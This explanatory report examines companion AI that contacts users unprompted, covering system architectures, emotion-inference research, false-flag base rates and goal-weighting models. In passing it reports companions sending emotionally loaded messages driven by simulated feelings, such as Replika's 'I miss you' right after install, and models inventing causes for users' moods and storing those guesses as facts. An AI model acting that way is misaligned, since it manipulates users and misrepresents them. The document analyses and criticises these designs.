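# User wellbeing and user autonomy when companion AI makes contact first

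## What it means for a companion AI to make contact first

A companion AI is an AI system that companies offer or people use mainly for an ongoing relationship, such as a friendship or romance, rather than for tasks. Replika, Nomi.AI and Character.AI are well-known examples. The simplest chatbots only reply to users' messages, but some companions now also send messages without the user writing first. These messages are called proactive outreach, and those that ask how the user is or offer support are called check-ins.

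Suppose a user tells a companion AI one evening that it has been a hard week and that a report is still unfinished, then writes nothing for three days. The system could send a reminder about the report, ask how the user is, draft part of the report and offer it, or stay silent. The user requested none of these, so whoever wrote the system's rules decides in advance, or the model decides at the time.

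### How many people use companions, and which products write first

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reported in November that 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look things up. Gault gives the sample as more than 16,000, but *Исследование* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Век, gives the exact number as 15,925.

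Respondents who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers could not tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI changes people's social lives, or whether something else explains both. Most companion users in the survey had at least one strong in-person friendship, although they are often pictured as having nobody else. About 93% of all respondents had such a friendship, and even if the other 7% all used a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users.

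Figures for other groups vary widely. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts the share of US adult internet users with significant emotional or social ties to AI at 27%. A 2025 Common Sense Media survey, cited in Gill's *Synthetic companionship in an age of disconnection*, found that just over half of US teenagers use companions at least a few times a month and 13% use them daily. The independent researcher Walter Pasquarelli found that nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 in the US and UK had some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Yet Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* adds that under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt a bond with an AI system, the highest rate of any age group. Much of this spread comes from the questions, since trying a chatbot for company once is a much lower bar than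 feeling attached to one. None of these figures shows how many people receive messages they did not ask for, which would be the most useful number here.

Replika's *How do I set up my app's notifications* tells users that once they turn notifications on, they will get messages throughout the day, some following up on an earlier conversation and some asking how they feel. In 2026 Luka, Replika's developer, promoted "proactive check-ins" as part of what it calls its biggest update since 2017, and its App Store listing for Replika promises check-ins "when it matters, not just when you open the app". Nomi.AI has a similar feature, which users must turn on. According to eSafety's *Nomi.AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the companion may then "carry out an activity" while the user is away and send a message about it. Meta has also tested follow-up messages, but only with people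 who had started the conversation, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*.

A companion AI can send an emotional message without inferring anything about the user. The researcher Claire Boine told Scientific American that two minutes after she downloaded Replika, it sent her "I miss you. Can I send you a selfie?" The app had almost no information about her by then, and the message expressed the agent's simulated feelings rather than an assessment of hers.

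### The same parts as an assistant

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, draws the usual contrast: a general assistant answers a question and the session closes, while a companion has a persistent character and a relationship that continues. Gill goes further and lists three properties of companions. They adapt to the user's emotional state, they seek out interaction and start conversations, and they present themselves as something like a person who cares. But if starting conversations is part of the definition, a Nomi with proactive messages switched off stops being a companion, which seems wrong. Purpose is the better test, and use has to count as well as marketing, since some people have made companions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose makers did not design them for it and say that such use is rare. (Legislators have definitions of their own.)

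An assistant that works in the background and a companion that makes contact first need the same three things: a memory that lasts from one conversation to the next, a timer (called a heartbeat) that wakes the model while the user is away, and a channel for sending messages. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, the heartbeat runs every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of login. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* explains that the system doesn't deliver messages until the owner picks a destination. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) reproduces the standard text given to the model at each waking in January 2026, which included instructions to consider outstanding tasks and also to "Checkup sometimes on your human" during the day.

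### Evidence from inside twelve systems

Companies rarely publish the code behind their companions, so open-source projects give the best view of how such systems work. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code, prompts, settings and documentation of twelve such projects. Four (Psycheros, Miru, N.E.K.O and pulse) present the agent as a friend, partner or character. Another four (Leon, Sentient, OpenClaw and GAIA) are assistants with the same mechanisms. Letta Code is advertised for both purposes, and the remaining three are components that add memory or timed wake-ups to other systems. The team found the companions mainly through social media and the assistants mainly through eight GitHub searches in October 2026. Screening left 93 eligible projects, from which two researchers chose the twelve. For each project, the team recorded how it handles memory, the agent's identity,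 unprompted contact, background activity and actions outside the chat.

Developers use the shared parts differently. If the user does not open the app one afternoon, the heartbeat in pulse wakes the model and offers it exploration, creation, outreach or rest. Even if the model picks rest, the program adds a short note about the interval to the model's record of itself, which the model reads on later wakings. Sentient, an assistant, can use the same afternoon to merge duplicate records about the user and resolve contradictions between them.

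Developers also differ in what they accept as a reason to write. GAIA's instructions reserve unprompted action for explicit reminders and tracked tasks, so GAIA should send nothing to the user with the hard week, who only mentioned the report. Under Miru's prompt, a long silence is a reason for a light greeting, even with no task behind it. Feng and colleagues point out that the lack of a task changes what it is like to say no. A person can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but a "thinking of you" message was never supposed to be helpful, and turning it down may feel like a rebuff.

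Feng and colleagues never ran any of the systems. If the code contains a rule that blocks messages at night, reading it carefully largely establishes what will happen at night. If there is only a sentence asking the model to be considerate, reading it establishes very little, because nobody has measured how often the model complies. "GAIA should send nothing" therefore describes only GAIA's instructions. The researchers picked projects partly for their contrasts, so their work can show that a design exists, but not how common it is or how Replika or any other closed commercial product works. Settings may also have changed since the versions they inspected.

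In their second study, the researchers interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37 who had built or modified their own companions. Each interview lasted about an hour. All ten were recruited through one social media platform, and nine described the agent as a romantic partner. Six had no programming experience when they began. Nine described an agent that could message them first, and seven said they had put the model on a timer, though the researchers did not check the systems against these descriptions. Because the interviewees went to some trouble to receive such messages, their accounts are good evidence of how unprompted contact can feel to someone who wants it and knows how it works, but poor evidence of how it feels to someone who gets messages because an app came with notifications on.

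### One message, step by step

*Proactive Messages*, the documentation for Iris, shows the sequence behind a single message most clearly. Iris is a personal agent with a persona, a memory and a calendar connection, and it falls somewhere between an assistant and a companion.

In Iris, a timer starts the process every 30 minutes. Other systems wait for an event, such as dylan-heartbeat, a component in Feng and colleagues' sample that wakes the model once the user has been silent for a set time. Ordinary program code in Iris then checks whether the user has the feature on, whether quiet hours or a do-not-disturb setting apply, and whether a conversation is already under way. Each of these checks is a gate, a rule in the code that can block a message whatever the model proposes. If the user with the unfinished report has set quiet hours from ten at night to seven in the morning, the quiet-hours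 gate stops the process at 3 a.m.

At ten in the morning, the program collects summaries of the three most recently active conversations, stored memories, the next two hours of the calendar, the weather, the time, and any guidance the user has written about when to get in touch. In the invented case, the model's input would describe a hard week and an unfinished report, and the last message would be three days old. The input would include nothing that has happened since, except what can be inferred from the calendar.

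From this, the model decides whether to send a message or leave the user alone, how urgent the message is, and whether to schedule another look later. The user's guidance informs this decision. According to one sample entry, a user who has had a conversation in the last two hours probably does not need another check-in. This is a prompt instruction, text that asks the model to behave in a certain way without any code to enforce it. Iris's developers acknowledge this, calling such entries preferences for the model to interpret and reserving the word "boundaries" for the gates.

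If the decision is to send a message, the model runs again to write it, this time with tools for searching its memory and checking the calendar. Code then saves the message, shows a notification and, if the user has connected the Telegram messaging app, sends the message to their phone. Whether or not a message is sent, the program logs the decision and the model's stated reason so the user can look them up. The order varies between systems. In Miru, the model first proposes to speak, and code then checks whether the user has recently been active before delivering anything.

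A companion AI needs an explicit way to stay silent, because a language model will produce some text whenever it is run. In Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, the program sends nothing if the model's entire reply is one of a few agreed marker words. Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway* warns that the program still sends a sentence that merely contains a marker. The component dylan-heartbeat has a similar marker for taking no action. It normally pushes any other output to the user's phone, even if that output is an explanation of why the user should be left alone.

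The timer also gives the model so many chances to write that a system very reluctant to do so at any given moment can be quite likely to write eventually. Over three days, a model that wakes every half hour wakes 144 times, or 90 times outside those quiet hours. If it had an independent 1% chance of deciding to write at each of those 90 wakings, the chance of at least one message would be 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. This figure is only an illustration, since the model reads nearly the same records each time and its real decisions are therefore not independent.

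### Where wellbeing and autonomy come apart

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Autonomy is a person's ability to direct their own life by their own reasons. The same act often serves both. If the user had asked on the first evening to be reminded about the report on day three, the reminder would respect their plan and probably help them, but this user didn't ask for one.

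Suppose a user who is tired and rather low has put their phone in a drawer to finish a report. A kind question from their companion AI might well cheer them up, but it would also draw them back to a phone they had decided to leave alone. Doing part of the report for them would help more than a question, but it would also take away more of their control, particularly if the report is an argument they wanted to work out for themselves.

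Or suppose the user is in bed, has not opened the report since that evening, and would rather nobody asked. If the companion stays silent, it respects that wish but leaves them in bed. A check-in might be the only thing that gets them talking, but it would go against what they want. A reminder would be accurate and about a goal they really do have, but it could easily make their day worse.

The system's records are the same in both versions: two remarks, and then 72 hours with no message.

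## How a system estimates a user's emotional state

After two remarks and 72 hours of silence, a companion AI can only guess how the user feels. An emotional state signal is any evidence a system uses to make such a guess. Some companions also simulate a mood of their own, but the term here refers only to evidence about the user's feelings.

A system can estimate a user's emotional state from four kinds of evidence. The user may say how they feel. The model may infer a feeling from wording, for instance when someone who usually writes long paragraphs answers "fine". A camera, microphone or phone may record facial expressions, tone of voice or poor sleep. Some systems also treat the absence of messages as evidence.

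### Words

*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026) compared emotion recognition from words with recognition from faces. Twenty people aged 22 to 90 each had two spoken conversations of about five minutes with a humanoid robot, which led the conversation and tried to evoke a particular emotion. Afterwards, the participants reported what they had felt. GPT-4, using only the words, identified the reported emotion in 45% of the 40 conversations. A facial recognition program scored 23.8% on the emotions it could detect, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

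GPT-4's score of 45% is only ten points above the 35% that a program would get by always answering "happiness", which participants reported after 14 of the 40 conversations. GPT-4 got 12 of those 14 right, but it mislabelled 16 of the 19 conversations after which people reported calm, attention or a neutral mood. That is a serious weakness in a system that decides whom to check on, because it should leave calm users alone. GPT-4 is an old model, and a newer one would probably do better on the same transcripts.

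One of GPT-4's typical mistakes was to confuse the subject of a story with the mood of the person telling it. If someone described having been scared and then finding it rather funny, GPT-4 tended to label them as feeling bad now. A system could make the same mistake with "It has been a hard week", since the week may have ended well.

People also leave things out of what they tell a companion. *LifeSide* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem, with 2,000 invented people who each have two to three years of history. At every turn, a language model writes the person's private thought, including whatever is bothering them, and then cuts it down to what the person would say aloud. The companion being tested receives only the spoken version.

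The team ran its tests on the first 100 of these users. GPT-5-mini detected that the user needed support, and began to offer it, in 42.4% of cases. When it was connected to various search and memory systems, the rate stayed between 39.6% and 45.2%. On multiple-choice questions about traits and preferences that users had never stated, no system reached 40% accuracy, and accuracy fell as the clues were spread over more sessions. Because these users are synthetic, the benchmark measures whether one model can recover information that another left implicit. The models tested were also mostly small or cheap, and none is among the strongest of late 2026.

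Scores are much higher when the user brings a crisis to the chatbot. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's lines. The median model met 82.5% of the clinicians' criteria for recognising the crisis. The best met 93.3% and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20.2%. Clinicians who judged the same replies agreed on these criteria 75.1% of the time. They differed over whether a reply has to name the distress or can show in some other way that the model has noticed it, so some of the models' apparent failures may be due to this disagreement.

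The 42.4% and 82.5% figures don't account for false alarms. A system that treated every message as a cry for help could score well on both measures but would be unbearable as a companion.

Models can also err in the other direction, even when the user has described their symptoms. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on psychiatric screening by language models, suggests that models may miss cases because they weigh symptoms against signs that the person is coping, functioning or supported. If the user had mentioned the hard week cheerfully and added that a friend was coming round, a model might discount the hard week because of the friend's visit.

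### Faces, voices and phones

The facial recognition program in the robot study labelled 25 of the 40 expressions as disgust or anger, although the participants mostly reported being happy, calm or attentive. Dragut and colleagues call this the "poker face" effect, in which people frown or keep still when they concentrate on talking to a machine. The 23.8% appears to be five correct answers out of 21, which is hard to distinguish from guessing.

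The robot also had a microphone, but the system used only the words people spoke, so the study has no data on tone of voice. Earlier research cited in the study found that combining speech and text worked better than using either alone, but most work of this kind used recordings or passive observation rather than live conversation with an AI.

A companion on a phone often can't see the user's face, but it may have access to the phone's records. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026) tested what a language model can infer from such records in *PULSE*, a research system unrelated to the companion called pulse. The data came from 50 cancer survivors who had answered short surveys three times a day for five weeks while their phones recorded movement, location, screen use and sleep. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared these records with each person's usual habits and predicted the answers to 4,112 completed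 surveys.

The researchers scored it by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of real cases caught + share of non-cases left alone) / 2

The model scored 0.716 at estimating whether someone's negative mood was high by their own standards when it could read the short diary entry that came with the survey, and 0.591 when it could not. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure. The 0.591 did not come from sensors alone, because the model could still look up the person's earlier survey answers. Without the diary, the score was 0.510, roughly chance, when the model received a fixed summary instead of choosing what to look up.

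The model did much better at predicting whether people would say they were available for support, scoring 0.713 without the diary and 0.722 with it. So phone data may help a companion choose a convenient moment for a message, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether somebody needs one. The sample was 90% women and 94% white, and everyone had had cancer, so the figures may not apply to companion users.

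Language models can produce confident explanations from thin data. For *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues collected 14,922 explanations that three small language models gave for unusual days in US college students' records, such as a day with far less movement than normal. They used another model to check each explanation for 16 ways of claiming more than the data support. When the models had no special instructions, their explanations contained between two and three of these errors on average. Typically, a model described the change correctly but then attributed it to a cause that the data did not establish, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

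Instructing the models to stay within the evidence reduced this overreach by 37% to 42%, depending on the dataset. The reduction was about 60% for GPT-5-nano but only 6% to 18% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Giving the models more data was less reliable, and it made almost no difference in the dataset with the most detail about students' classes and schedules. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when there is enough evidence for a plausible story but too little to show that it is true. The invented case carries this risk, because a hard week, an unfinished report and three silent days make it natural to infer that the person is overwhelmed, and that inference may be completely wrong.

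### Silence

Silence is evidence of distress only if distressed users go silent more often than other users. If two in five users in both groups stop writing for three days, a system cannot infer anything about distress from a three-day silence.

Research on missed survey prompts is an imperfect test of this, and the results are mixed. In *Ecological Assessment of Transdiagnostic Clinical Symptoms in Serious Mental Illness*, participants answered daily phone surveys slightly more often when their depression was above their own average, which surprised the researchers. In *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation*, a study of psychotherapy outpatients in Germany, neither earlier suicidal thoughts nor earlier feelings of being trapped predicted missed prompts. *A Change Would Do You Good…or Would It?* found that adolescent girls who usually felt less negative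 emotion were more likely to miss a later depression assessment.

Some evidence supports the intuitive view that people answer fewer prompts when they feel bad. *Real-life Psychological Experiences and Cardiac Autonomic Physiology*, a study of about 300 heart attack survivors, found that people with more negative mood answered somewhat fewer prompts. The correlation was weak (−0.22), and stressful moments had almost no correlation with answering (0.04). Wang and colleagues also cite research in which mood predicted missed prompts in some groups.

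People often miss prompts for ordinary reasons. *In the moment, out of reach?* reports the reasons adolescents gave for missing theirs. They were asleep for most of the early morning prompts they missed, at school for most of the late morning ones, and at work for many of the evening ones.

None of this transfers neatly to companions. Survey participants have agreed to answer questions, whereas the user with the unfinished report has not been asked anything, and three days is much longer than one missed prompt. The phone study doesn't resolve this either, because the diary entries hidden from its model were ones people had completed. Someone who has actually stopped responding may have left the phone at home, which would make the sensor data less useful too. On this evidence, silence alone should change an estimate of someone's mood very little. It ought to count for more if the user normally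 writes every day, but even then it shows only that something has changed.

Developers estimate users' emotional states in very different ways. Feng and colleagues found a prompt in Miru that describes silence as a possible sign of restraint and a long absence as a possible sign of coldness. While the app is running, Miru also adjusts a numerical estimate of the user's mood as the absence grows, even if its only new information is that time has passed. Restraint and coldness both concern the user's feelings towards the companion, but a user who has put their phone away to finish a report may feel neither.

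The companion pulse tells the model how long it has been since the user's last message and marks the older conversation as no longer live, so that the model doesn't reply to a three-day-old remark as though the user had just made it. This is a better design because it separates what the system has observed from what somebody might conclude. The model can still draw its own conclusions, though, and the explanations of unusual student days suggest that models do so readily.

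### How often a flag is right

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the users it flags if few of the users it checks are in distress. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1,000 users have gone silent and 50 of them are in distress. A detector that catches 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950 would flag 40 users who are in distress and 95 who are not.

| | In distress | Not in distress | Total |
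|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 135 people, of whom 40 are in distress, so about 30% of its flags are correct. It misses another ten people who are in distress.

The detector in this example is better than the one in the phone study. With the diary available, Wang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 16.9% for high negative mood. Together with the balanced accuracy of 0.716, this implies that the model detected about 60% of real cases. High negative mood was common in their data, at roughly 32% of entries, so a little over 60% of flags were correct. Among the 1,000 silent users, the same model would detect 30 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 161 of the others, so only about 16% of flags would be correct. High negative mood is also much milder than distress, and a silent user has not written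 a diary entry for the model to use.

One way to improve on this is to act only on the most confident predictions. In the phone study, average accuracy across four kinds of prediction was 66.9% when the model's confidence was below 0.65 and 82.5% when it was above 0.80. But the system then misses more people who need help.

The other way is to look at a group in which distress is more common. Suppose the system considers only users who said something worrying before they went quiet, and 200 in every 1,000 of them are in distress (another invented figure). The original detector would then flag 160 people correctly and 80 wrongly, so two thirds of its flags would be right. What the user said on the first evening may therefore be more useful than anything the system can learn from the three days that followed.

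A figure of 30% may be good enough if the flag only triggers a light greeting, but it is far too low if the system will contact a relative.

### How a guess becomes a record

If the system misjudges a user's emotional state and sends one unnecessary message, the user can ignore the message. The error can do harm for much longer if the system also stores its estimate.

Miru stores impressions of the user that the model forms from dialogue, and its instructions direct the model to look for emotional triggers and habits. GAIA's prompt, by contrast, instructs the model to count only the user's own statements as evidence about the user, not the assistant's claims. It also instructs the model to separate lasting facts from temporary states, which expire.

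Under GAIA's instructions, the model should record the user's hard week as a temporary state and the report as an untracked task. A system that stores impressions might instead record that the user withdraws under pressure. The model may read this entry the next time it runs. If the user then goes quiet during a weekend away, the model may take the silence as further evidence and strengthen the entry. The entry then looks like a well-supported fact about the user's character, but all of its support comes from silences that the model interpreted in light of its own earlier guess.

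This sequence could happen, but Feng and colleagues did not observe it because they did not run Miru. GAIA's rule is only a prompt instruction.

The rule also has drawbacks. If people often hide what is bothering them, as the invented users in LifeSide do, a system that records only statements will have no information about some of the users who most need support. The rule could also fail to keep guesses out of the record. If the assistant asks "You've been a bit withdrawn lately, haven't you?" and a tired user answers "I suppose so", the guess has arguably become the user's own statement. A sensible compromise would be to let the model use an inference in the current conversation, but require it to label it as an inference, give it an expiry date and show it to the user before keeping it for longer.

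Correcting a record can be difficult because the old information may remain in storage or return later. The companion N.E.K.O is instructed to keep a history of the user's corrections, which makes it less likely that the old version will return unnoticed. In the companion pulse and in GAIA, the old fact stays in storage alongside its replacement, marked as out of date. The assistant Leon marks a record as deleted, then removes it permanently after a retention period. Pulse also prompts the model to revise its account of the user if nothing has changed for 30 days, but a revision based on the same records could easily repeat the original mistake.

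Ombre Brain, a memory component for companions, lets memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled. It archives faded memories instead of deleting them. Under this kind of formula, a mistaken memory of a crisis could outlast an accurate memory of an ordinary week because the model gave the crisis a higher emotional score. The user could correct the mistake only if they knew the entry existed. An ordinary conversation would not reveal whether a sympathetic reply was based on something they had said or something the model had guessed.

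## How an emotional signal changes what an agent prioritises

An estimate of the user's mood matters only if it changes what the system does. In the invented case, the companion AI has at least three conflicting goals: getting the report finished, comforting the user and leaving them alone. Goal priority is the weight a system gives one goal relative to its others when choosing what to do. An emotional state signal that shifts these weights can change whether the same two remarks and 72 hours of silence lead to a reminder, a question or no message.

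### From Simon's interrupt to Moors's cycles

The idea that emotion reorders goals is much older than companion AI. In the early 1960s, programs that simulated human thinking mostly pursued a single top-level goal. The psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that people nearly always act from several motives and never think entirely without feeling. Herbert Simon replied in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) with a theory of how a mind that can do only a few things at once serves many goals.

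Simon argued that goals usually queue. A new goal waits until the person achieves the current one, does well enough on it, or runs out of time or methods to try. Because some needs can't wait, the mind also requires an interrupt, a process that monitors for urgent conditions while other work continues and can set that work aside. Simon gave this interrupt the properties that people usually ascribe to emotion. Its triggers include sudden loud noises, bodily needs and memories that arouse anxiety. After the interruption, the mind may resume what it was doing or abandon it.

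A message from the user saying they couldn't cope would be a good reason to interrupt a planned reminder. Three days of silence is less like an alarm and more like hunger in Simon's account, where the drive grows with the hours since the last meal until it crosses a threshold. A developer could easily program the urge to make contact in the same way. But a count of silent hours measures only elapsed time, not a real shortage like the lack of food behind an animal's hunger.

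In the abstract of *Emotions as High-Impact Decisions* (2026), on PhilPeople, the psychologist Agnes Moors proposes that most behaviour and feelings, emotional or not, arise from many goal-directed cycles that compete with one another. *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues, including Moors, 2026) describes a single cycle. A person compares the situation with a goal. If there is a gap, they can change the goal, reinterpret the situation or act. If they act, they choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the probability that the option will close the gap multiplied by the value of the goal. The outcome then becomes the starting point for the next cycle. On this view, fear is ordinary decision-making with a highly valued goal at stake, rather than a special process that interrupts it.

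The most disputed part of Moors's theory is the conclusion that psychology can explain emotional behaviour without a separate concept of emotion. *Moors’ Eliminativism Cross-Examined* (2026) rejects this conclusion, and Moors's *Author Reply* (2026) names Scarantino, Bonard, Pacherie and Prinz as critics of it. *Some Reflections on the Goal-Directed Theory of Emotion* accepts that emotional episodes involve decisions, but objects that the theory has trouble explaining extreme emotions and irrational ones, such as a fear that persists after the person has judged the thing harmless. It argues that explaining such fears requires two mechanisms. Software designers don't have to settle this dispute, because one program can contain both a set of weights and an interrupt.

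Hilpert and colleagues also turned the theory into a program, the first to implement it. Affect, meaning how good or bad things feel, is the sum of two parts:

total affect = affect from the gap + affect from the best available action

In one simulation the agent's goal is to throw a six, which has a value of 1. Before the agent can throw, the gap is 5 and affect is −5. Once it can throw, the one-in-six chance of success adds 1/6, so affect rises to about −4.83. Throwing a six raises affect to +1. In the all-or-nothing version, any other number returns it to −5. In another simulation the agent walks down a corridor with a 10% risk of falling into a trap at each step. If the agent knows the odds, affect rises as the end gets closer and drops sharply if the agent falls.

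In this program, the same calculation picks the action and produces affect, which has no further influence on the choice. The agent also has only one goal, so the simulations cannot show priorities changing.

### Whose emotion changes the weights

A designer who wants emotion to change an agent's priorities has to decide whose emotion to use. One option is the system's estimate of the user's state. If the user sounds exhausted, the system gives more weight to comforting them or leaving them alone, and less to the report. The other option is the agent's own simulated state. Three days without conversation might lower the companion's simulated mood, which raises the weight on making contact. The companion then sends a message even though the system has no new information about the user.

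An agent's estimate of the user's mood is often wrong, but the user can correct it. When the agent acts on its own simulated loneliness, the user has no error to correct, because a loneliness of 0.8 is 0.8 by definition. The user can only dislike what it leads to. Messages from the two designs may also read exactly the same, so the user can't tell from the words whether a message came from the agent's simulated state or from concern about the user.

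### Learning the weights

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, show how a system can learn when to change its priorities. They train the two parts of their method one after the other.

The inner controller learns how to act by practising under many different weightings of its goals, with a separate reward for each goal. For each possible action, it learns to estimate the future return for each goal. This list of estimates is Q(s, a, w), where s is the situation, a is the action and w is the set of weights. Liu and colleagues then freeze the controller so that it stops learning.

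The outer network learns what to prioritise. It takes in the situation and puts out the weights, none of which is negative and which always add up to 1:

w = e(s)

The frozen controller then picks the action with the highest weighted value:

a = the action with the largest w · Q(s, a, w)

The dot means that each goal's value is multiplied by its weight and the results are added together. The outer network trains on one high-level goal. In the experiments this was survival, with a reward of 1 for each step the agent stayed alive and 0 when the episode ended. With no hand-written rule such as "when energy is low, look for energy", the network had to learn which weights kept the agent alive longer. Liu and colleagues call this shifting of priorities an "emotional preference", but they don't claim that the agent feels anything.

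The same arithmetic works for the user with the unfinished report. Suppose the goals are the task, comfort and being left alone. The invented values, in that order, are (8, 1, 2) for a reminder, (1, 7, 3) for asking how the user is, and (0, 2, 9) for silence.

| Weights (task, comfort, left alone) | Reminder | Asking how they are | Silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | Reminder |
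| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 2.6 | 5.0 | 3.0 | Asking |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.0 | Silence |

With the top row's weights, the reminder scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.4. The example keeps the action values the same in every row. In the real method, Q also depends on w, because an action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards, which depends on its priorities.

The agent's choice can change abruptly even when the weights change gradually. If the weight on being left alone stays at 0.2, the agent sends the reminder when the weight on the task is above about 0.38 and asks the question when it is below that. A small error in the mood estimate can therefore change the choice only near that threshold.

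The values also leave out what the system could learn by asking a question. Stussi and Sander (2026), commenting on Moors's theory, treat seeking information as a decision that several goals drive together. "How are you?" is a good example because it may comfort the user and the answer would give the system the user's own statement in place of a guess. A system that assigned a separate value to this information would ask more often, particularly when it was very uncertain about how the user was, as it would be after three days of silence.

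### What happened in the grid worlds

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments in small simulated grid worlds, without companion AI or human participants. In the basic version, the agent moves around a 3 × 3 grid with a fruit tree and a box of batteries. Fruit earns reward for an achievement goal, and a battery restores the agent's energy. The agent starts with six units of energy and uses one for each action. The episode ends if the energy runs out or the agent asks for help.

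A larger version has a 4 × 4 grid, a second fruit tree, a safety goal and a danger zone. Entering the centre of the danger zone ends the episode, and entering any of its other cells ends the episode half the time.

The team compared the learned weights with fixed weights, with an agent trained directly on survival that had no weights, and with two hand-written rules. One rule puts energy first when energy is low, and the other does so for as long as a battery remains. The table gives averages per episode.

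| Method | Steps survived, 3 × 3 | Fruit, 3 × 3 | Steps survived, 4 × 4 | Fruit, 4 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training on survival | 16.00 | 0.09 | 16.26 | 0.03 |
| Learned weights | 14.97 | 1.37 | 14.81 | 0.76 |
| Battery rule | 14.53 | 1.24 | 14.39 | 1.12 |
| Energy rule | 11.81 | 1.47 | 13.62 | 1.78 |
| Best fixed weights | 12.88 | 1.75 | 14.24 | 0.45 |

The learned weights kept the agent alive longer than any fixed weights, so changing priorities with the situation did help. In the small grid, though, the one-line battery rule, which involves no learning, achieved about four fifths of the learned weights' improvement over the best fixed weights. In the larger grid it achieved only about a quarter, but the whole improvement there was little more than half a step, and individual episodes varied by about nine steps.

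The weights mostly made sense. Over 1,000 test episodes in the small grid, more than half of the situations led to weights almost entirely on energy. About 18% led to weights almost entirely on achievement, and in 93% of those the batteries were already gone. The agent typically secured energy first and turned to fruit once no more energy was available.

Some weights were harder to explain. In the larger grid, the network sometimes gave energy the top priority when no battery was left. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to gaps in the inner controller's training. In some low-energy situations that were rare in that training, the actions stored under "energy" happened to prolong survival, so the outer network selected them. This weakens their claim that people can inspect the weights to see what the agent is prioritising. A companion's log might likewise show a high weight on comfort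 merely because comforting messages scored well.

The outer network also cannot invent behaviour. It can only choose among actions that the inner controller would take under some set of weights. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost, which in simplified form is:

loss ≤ γ / (1 − γ) × ε × best achievable value

Here γ is how much the agent values the future, from 0 to just under 1, and ε measures how far the available actions are from the ideal ones. If the controller always has the ideal action, ε is zero and nothing is lost. Otherwise the limit is of little use. With γ at 0.99, a single missing action can raise ε to 2 and the limit to 198 times the best achievable value, which guarantees nothing. In practice, if a companion's controller never learned to stay silent, no weight on being left alone will make it do so.

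In the grid worlds, the agent is given its exact energy level and the location of everything, whereas a companion would have to guess the user's mood. The outer network also has no memory, so it would respond the same way to a user who has been tired for an hour as to one who has been tired for a month, unless its input includes that history.

### Auri and CompanionAgent

Auri is a working companion that uses both the agent's simulated state and the user's estimated one. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling*, built it as a pet-like character on an instant-messaging app, where it sends greetings and posts about its simulated day. Its own state includes energy, mood and arousal. When the program chooses Auri's next activity, such as resting or going to a concert, low energy shifts the weight towards bodily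 needs:

score = w × match with bodily needs + (1 − w) × match with psychological and social needs

The weight w is 1 − σ(energy), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. If the curve has its standard form, w falls from 0.5 to about 0.27 as energy rises from 0 to 1. Even at zero energy, half of the weight stays on the other needs.

The program uses the user's state at a different point, when it chooses the style of its reply. It estimates how the user feels, then puts listening first if the user is distressed and keeps deeper conversation for better moods. It also checks for signs of danger with keywords and several language-model classifiers. If these detect a medium or high risk, the program replaces its ordinary reply with a calming one, which is very close to Simon's interrupt.

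Auri's simulated mood affects its replies too. In one illustration, Auri begins in a low mood and turns inward. A pleasant simulated meal restores its mood, and it can then respond playfully and supportively when the user has a mishap. It is hard to see why the support a user gets should depend on a simulated meal.

Qin and colleagues tested Auri with 96 people aged 18 to 26. In the main study, 54 of them used it for two weeks. Some groups had a version with one component missing in the first week, and everyone had the full version in the second. Participants rated how their feelings changed after using Auri on a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant much better. Among those who began without Auri's emotional component, the average rating rose from 3.20 in the first week to 3.93 in the second. Ratings rose almost as much in the group that had the full version throughout, from 3.17 to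 3.83, so familiarity with Auri, rather than the emotional component, could explain most of the increase.

The other 42 participants compared Auri with a chatbot that remembered facts but had no emotional model. They rated Auri 3.67 on average and the other chatbot 3.24, but they used Auri for five days and the other chatbot for two. The study did not separately test the rule that puts listening first, so the rule's effect on distressed users is unknown.

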